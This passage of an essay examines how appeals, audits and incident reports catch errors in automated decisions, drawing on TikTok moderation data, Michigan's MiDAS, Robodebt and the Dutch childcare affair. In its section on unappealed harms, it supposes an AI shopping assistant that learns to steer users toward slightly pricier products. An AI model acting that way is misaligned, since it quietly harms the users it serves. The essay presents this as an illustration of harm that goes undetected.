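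TikTok's minimum error rate is hard to work out because the company reported two different totals for its moderation decisions. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions in those six months. That is 2.8% of the 259 million moderation actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its terms, but 4.2% of the 169 million it filed in the EU's public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found this discrepancy between the totals and larger ones at other platforms. Neither percentage is a reliable minimum, because some complaints concern earlier decisions or posts that TikTok left up.

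The same records provide little evidence on whether automated decisions are reversed more often, because platforms label automation inconsistently. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs that way, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X labelled almost all of its decisions as manual, although it acted nearly instantly.

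Users can also appeal to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. Where the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. The rate was 52% for posts the platform removed and 63% for posts it left up. People who report harmful content therefore also catch many errors, at least in the cases they choose to pursue.

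But in 7,378 cases, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. These rulings don't show whether the original decision was wrong, and counting them as detected errors would put the platforms' error rate at 88%. Default rulings may also inflate Maynard's figure for all independent bodies, that 85.5% of decided disputes went against the platform. A default ruling may not help the user either, because the centre's rulings are not binding.

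### Errors that reached the people who did not appeal

Michigan is a rare case in which a government later checked the decisions that nobody had appealed. In 2013, its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that scanned claims for fraud and, until August 2015, could issue findings without a person checking them. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

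The state then reviewed 62,784 cases, including 40,195 that MiDAS had decided alone. It reversed 85% of those, according to the business association SBAM. The two figures don't cover exactly the same cases, but they suggest that people who never appealed had been wronged almost as often as the few who did.

Where an investigator had also looked at a case, the state reversed 44% of the findings. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, or the software may have sent investigators a different kind of case. Either way, 44% is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud. The State of Michigan said that in most of the reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. So the fraud findings were wrong, but some of these people may still have owed money.

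Many people couldn't appeal because the agency had never notified them. Those it did notify had 30 days to appeal, and faced repayments and penalties of up to four times the amount. A claimant named Patterson won after spending $2,000 on a lawyer, according to Michigan Public (2015). Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers, saw "case after case after case" like Patterson's and linked the cases to the new software.

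Judges had noticed too. Government Technology reports that in April 2014, one blamed a fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency let the system run without human checks for another 15 months.

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued even longer after its appeals bodies had identified the fault. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Anyone with irregular work could have explained why this was wrong. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and claim benefits for the other half. Their total income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the scheme would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

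Many people affected by Australia's Robodebt scheme caught the error in its income averaging. From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made a series of decisions that questioned the averaging, a minister said in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The department running the scheme neither followed the tribunal's reasoning nor appealed, and it continued to average other people's incomes. The Canberra Times explains that an appeal would have moved the cases to a higher tier of the tribunal, where the decisions would have become public.

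Information was also poorly shared within the government. The manager of an appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily (2023). The government stopped raising debts based only on averaging in November 2019. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A class action, settled in 2020, led the government to cancel the debts, which the individual appeals had not done.

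In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the courts failed to protect parents who had the right facts. The tax authority accused thousands of parents of fraud. A risk model that used nationality selected some applications for checking, and officials made the decisions. The authority often reclaimed a full year's benefit over a small shortfall in what parents had paid towards childcare. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the tax authority, lawmakers and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

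Agarwal and colleagues describe a general form of this problem. If the original system and the appeal reviewer misread a policy in the same way, few appeals succeed and the system appears accurate. A low reversal rate may therefore mean only that the reviewers share the system's mistake, although a high rate is still evidence of error.

### Harms that nobody appeals

Even in these cases, many of the people harmed knew that an agency had demanded money and had some idea why the demand was wrong, and a correct ruling could get the money returned. Capable AI systems will often cause harm that the people affected don't know about, can't explain, or can't reverse through a ruling.

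Suppose the engineer's company releases the code with the lost-update bug. A customer changes their delivery address just as another process updates the account, and the old address comes back. Or suppose an AI shopping assistant learns to favour slightly more expensive products, so that ten million users each pay €0.30 more a month, a total of €3 million.

| | Benefits claimant | Customer with the lost update | User of the shopping assistant |
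|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know they were affected? | Yes, when the payments stop | Perhaps, when a parcel goes to the wrong address | Almost never |
| Can they recognise the error? | Yes, from the payslip | They know the address is wrong but not why | Only by comparing many people's purchases |
| Can anyone still repair the harm? | Usually, by restoring payments and arrears | If the company kept a record of the change and nothing important was in the parcel | Yes, by refunding everyone, once someone finds the fault |

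Unlike the engineer, the customer knows that they changed the address. If enough customers complain and somebody compares the complaints, the company could find the bug without anyone having understood the code in advance. But each customer may assume that they forgot to click "save", and support staff who see only the old address may agree.

A claimant fights a wrong decision because the whole loss falls on them. The shopping assistant's users share the loss, so each has little reason to investigate. Disputing 30 cents isn't worth an hour, even for someone who suspects the truth.

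Law can help with the first condition by requiring notice. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts someone's content to state the facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how to seek redress. The company would find it hard to write a comparable notice for the lost update because it doesn't know the update was lost.

Recognising an error can be difficult even for an affected person with a lawyer. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in American public defence about challenging facial recognition, DNA analysis and other forensic software. The interviewees struggled to get information about the tools, find experts and persuade judges and jurors to be sceptical. Their clients may know they weren't at the scene without knowing where the software went wrong. Several interviewees said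 that prosecutors or software companies withdrew the evidence once a judge allowed a thorough examination. Withdrawal may help that defendant, but any fault in the software remains undiscovered when it is used in later cases.

Some harms are also irreversible. No review could bring back the children killed at Minab, and an appeal can't undo a catastrophe that an AI system has already caused. When a system could cause a catastrophe, its overseers have to find the error before anyone is affected.

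### Substitutes for an appeal

Incident reporting collects complaints that mean little separately but can reveal a pattern together. WISeR provides some evidence that this works. Hanson reports that in March 2026, after several complaints from healthcare providers, the government warned one contractor about "denial patterns that raise questions". It had already told a second contractor that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, and a third that the contractor had sent no decision letters. Patients can hardly appeal a decision they never receive, but their doctors can report that it hasn't arrived.

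The public learned of these warnings because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about the warning letters, which don't establish that the problems deprived anyone of necessary care. Incident reports can direct an investigation, but like appeals, they miss problems that nobody notices.

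Outside auditors can look for errors that nobody has reported. Michigan's Auditor General found that many people did not know they had been accused, and METR's researchers found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. An auditor could send the shopping assistant thousands of identical requests and compare its recommendations with the cheapest suitable products.

An audit of that kind needs better records than many companies provide. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 of them in the EU database. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish an accuracy figure but doesn't define accuracy or require a target set in advance. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody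 overturned, and raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

People can also challenge a rule before it harms them. Some AI developers, for example, publish the principles their models should follow, so users can object to any they think are unfair. This kind of public scrutiny might have stopped Robodebt, because the fault was in a rule that anyone with irregular work could have understood. It would not have found the lost update, because nobody chose to lose customers' data. People also can't tell from the published principles whether a model follows them.

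### AI help for people who appeal

AI assistance could help appeals catch more errors if it reached people who would otherwise give up. A person whose post disappears may not know which rule they supposedly broke. Trujillo and colleagues cite work by Eßer and Spanakis (2025), who used TikTok's records to test whether language models and search methods could match a moderation decision to the relevant clause of the platform's policy. A correct match would give an appellant something specific to dispute, but the test didn't measure whether anyone won more appeals.

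More help would lead to more appeals. If the share of Medicare Advantage denials that are appealed rose from 11.5% to 50%, insurers would have to review about 2.05 million cases a year instead of 470,000. The same staff would have less than a quarter as much time for each case. Regulators would also learn much more about the error rate, since 500 of every 1,000 denials would remain unexamined instead of 885. But fluent, AI-written appeals might make weak cases harder to distinguish from strong ones, and reviewers might respond by trusting all appeals less.

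An agency could go further and give each side an AI advocate, with an official as the judge. Benefits appeals suit this method in one respect, because the official can often settle the dispute by checking a document. The evidence so far comes from related tasks. Debates helped people in a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, but the questions were scientific and technological. AI assistance also helped in the default-judgment study from the same year, but as recommendations, not opposing arguments.

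Two AI advocates working from the agency's file would also lack the payslip, so they could argue about whether the payment looked like wages with no evidence that it was back pay. An advocate that asked the claimant what the money was for, and which documents could prove it, would probably help more than one that argued well. The agency's advocate should also not be much better than the claimant's, or the official may end up judging the quality of the models rather than the case.

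Letting AI decide the appeal would be cheaper still, but it would not satisfy a legal right to human review. Where the GDPR's right to contest applies, the organisation must offer "human intervention on the part of the controller" (quoted by Lyons and colleagues). Colorado's draft ban on automated help for reviewers would also have prevented AI from deciding appeals, though it did not stop the person appealing from using such help. An official who signs whatever the AI recommends would face the same objection as a token reviewer of the original decision.

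An organisation might try to keep the savings by letting AI grant appeals and sending only the proposed refusals to a person. Someone whose appeal was granted would have little reason to demand human intervention under the GDPR. The Digital Services Act is stricter. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from deciding them solely by automated means, with no exception for complaints that succeed.
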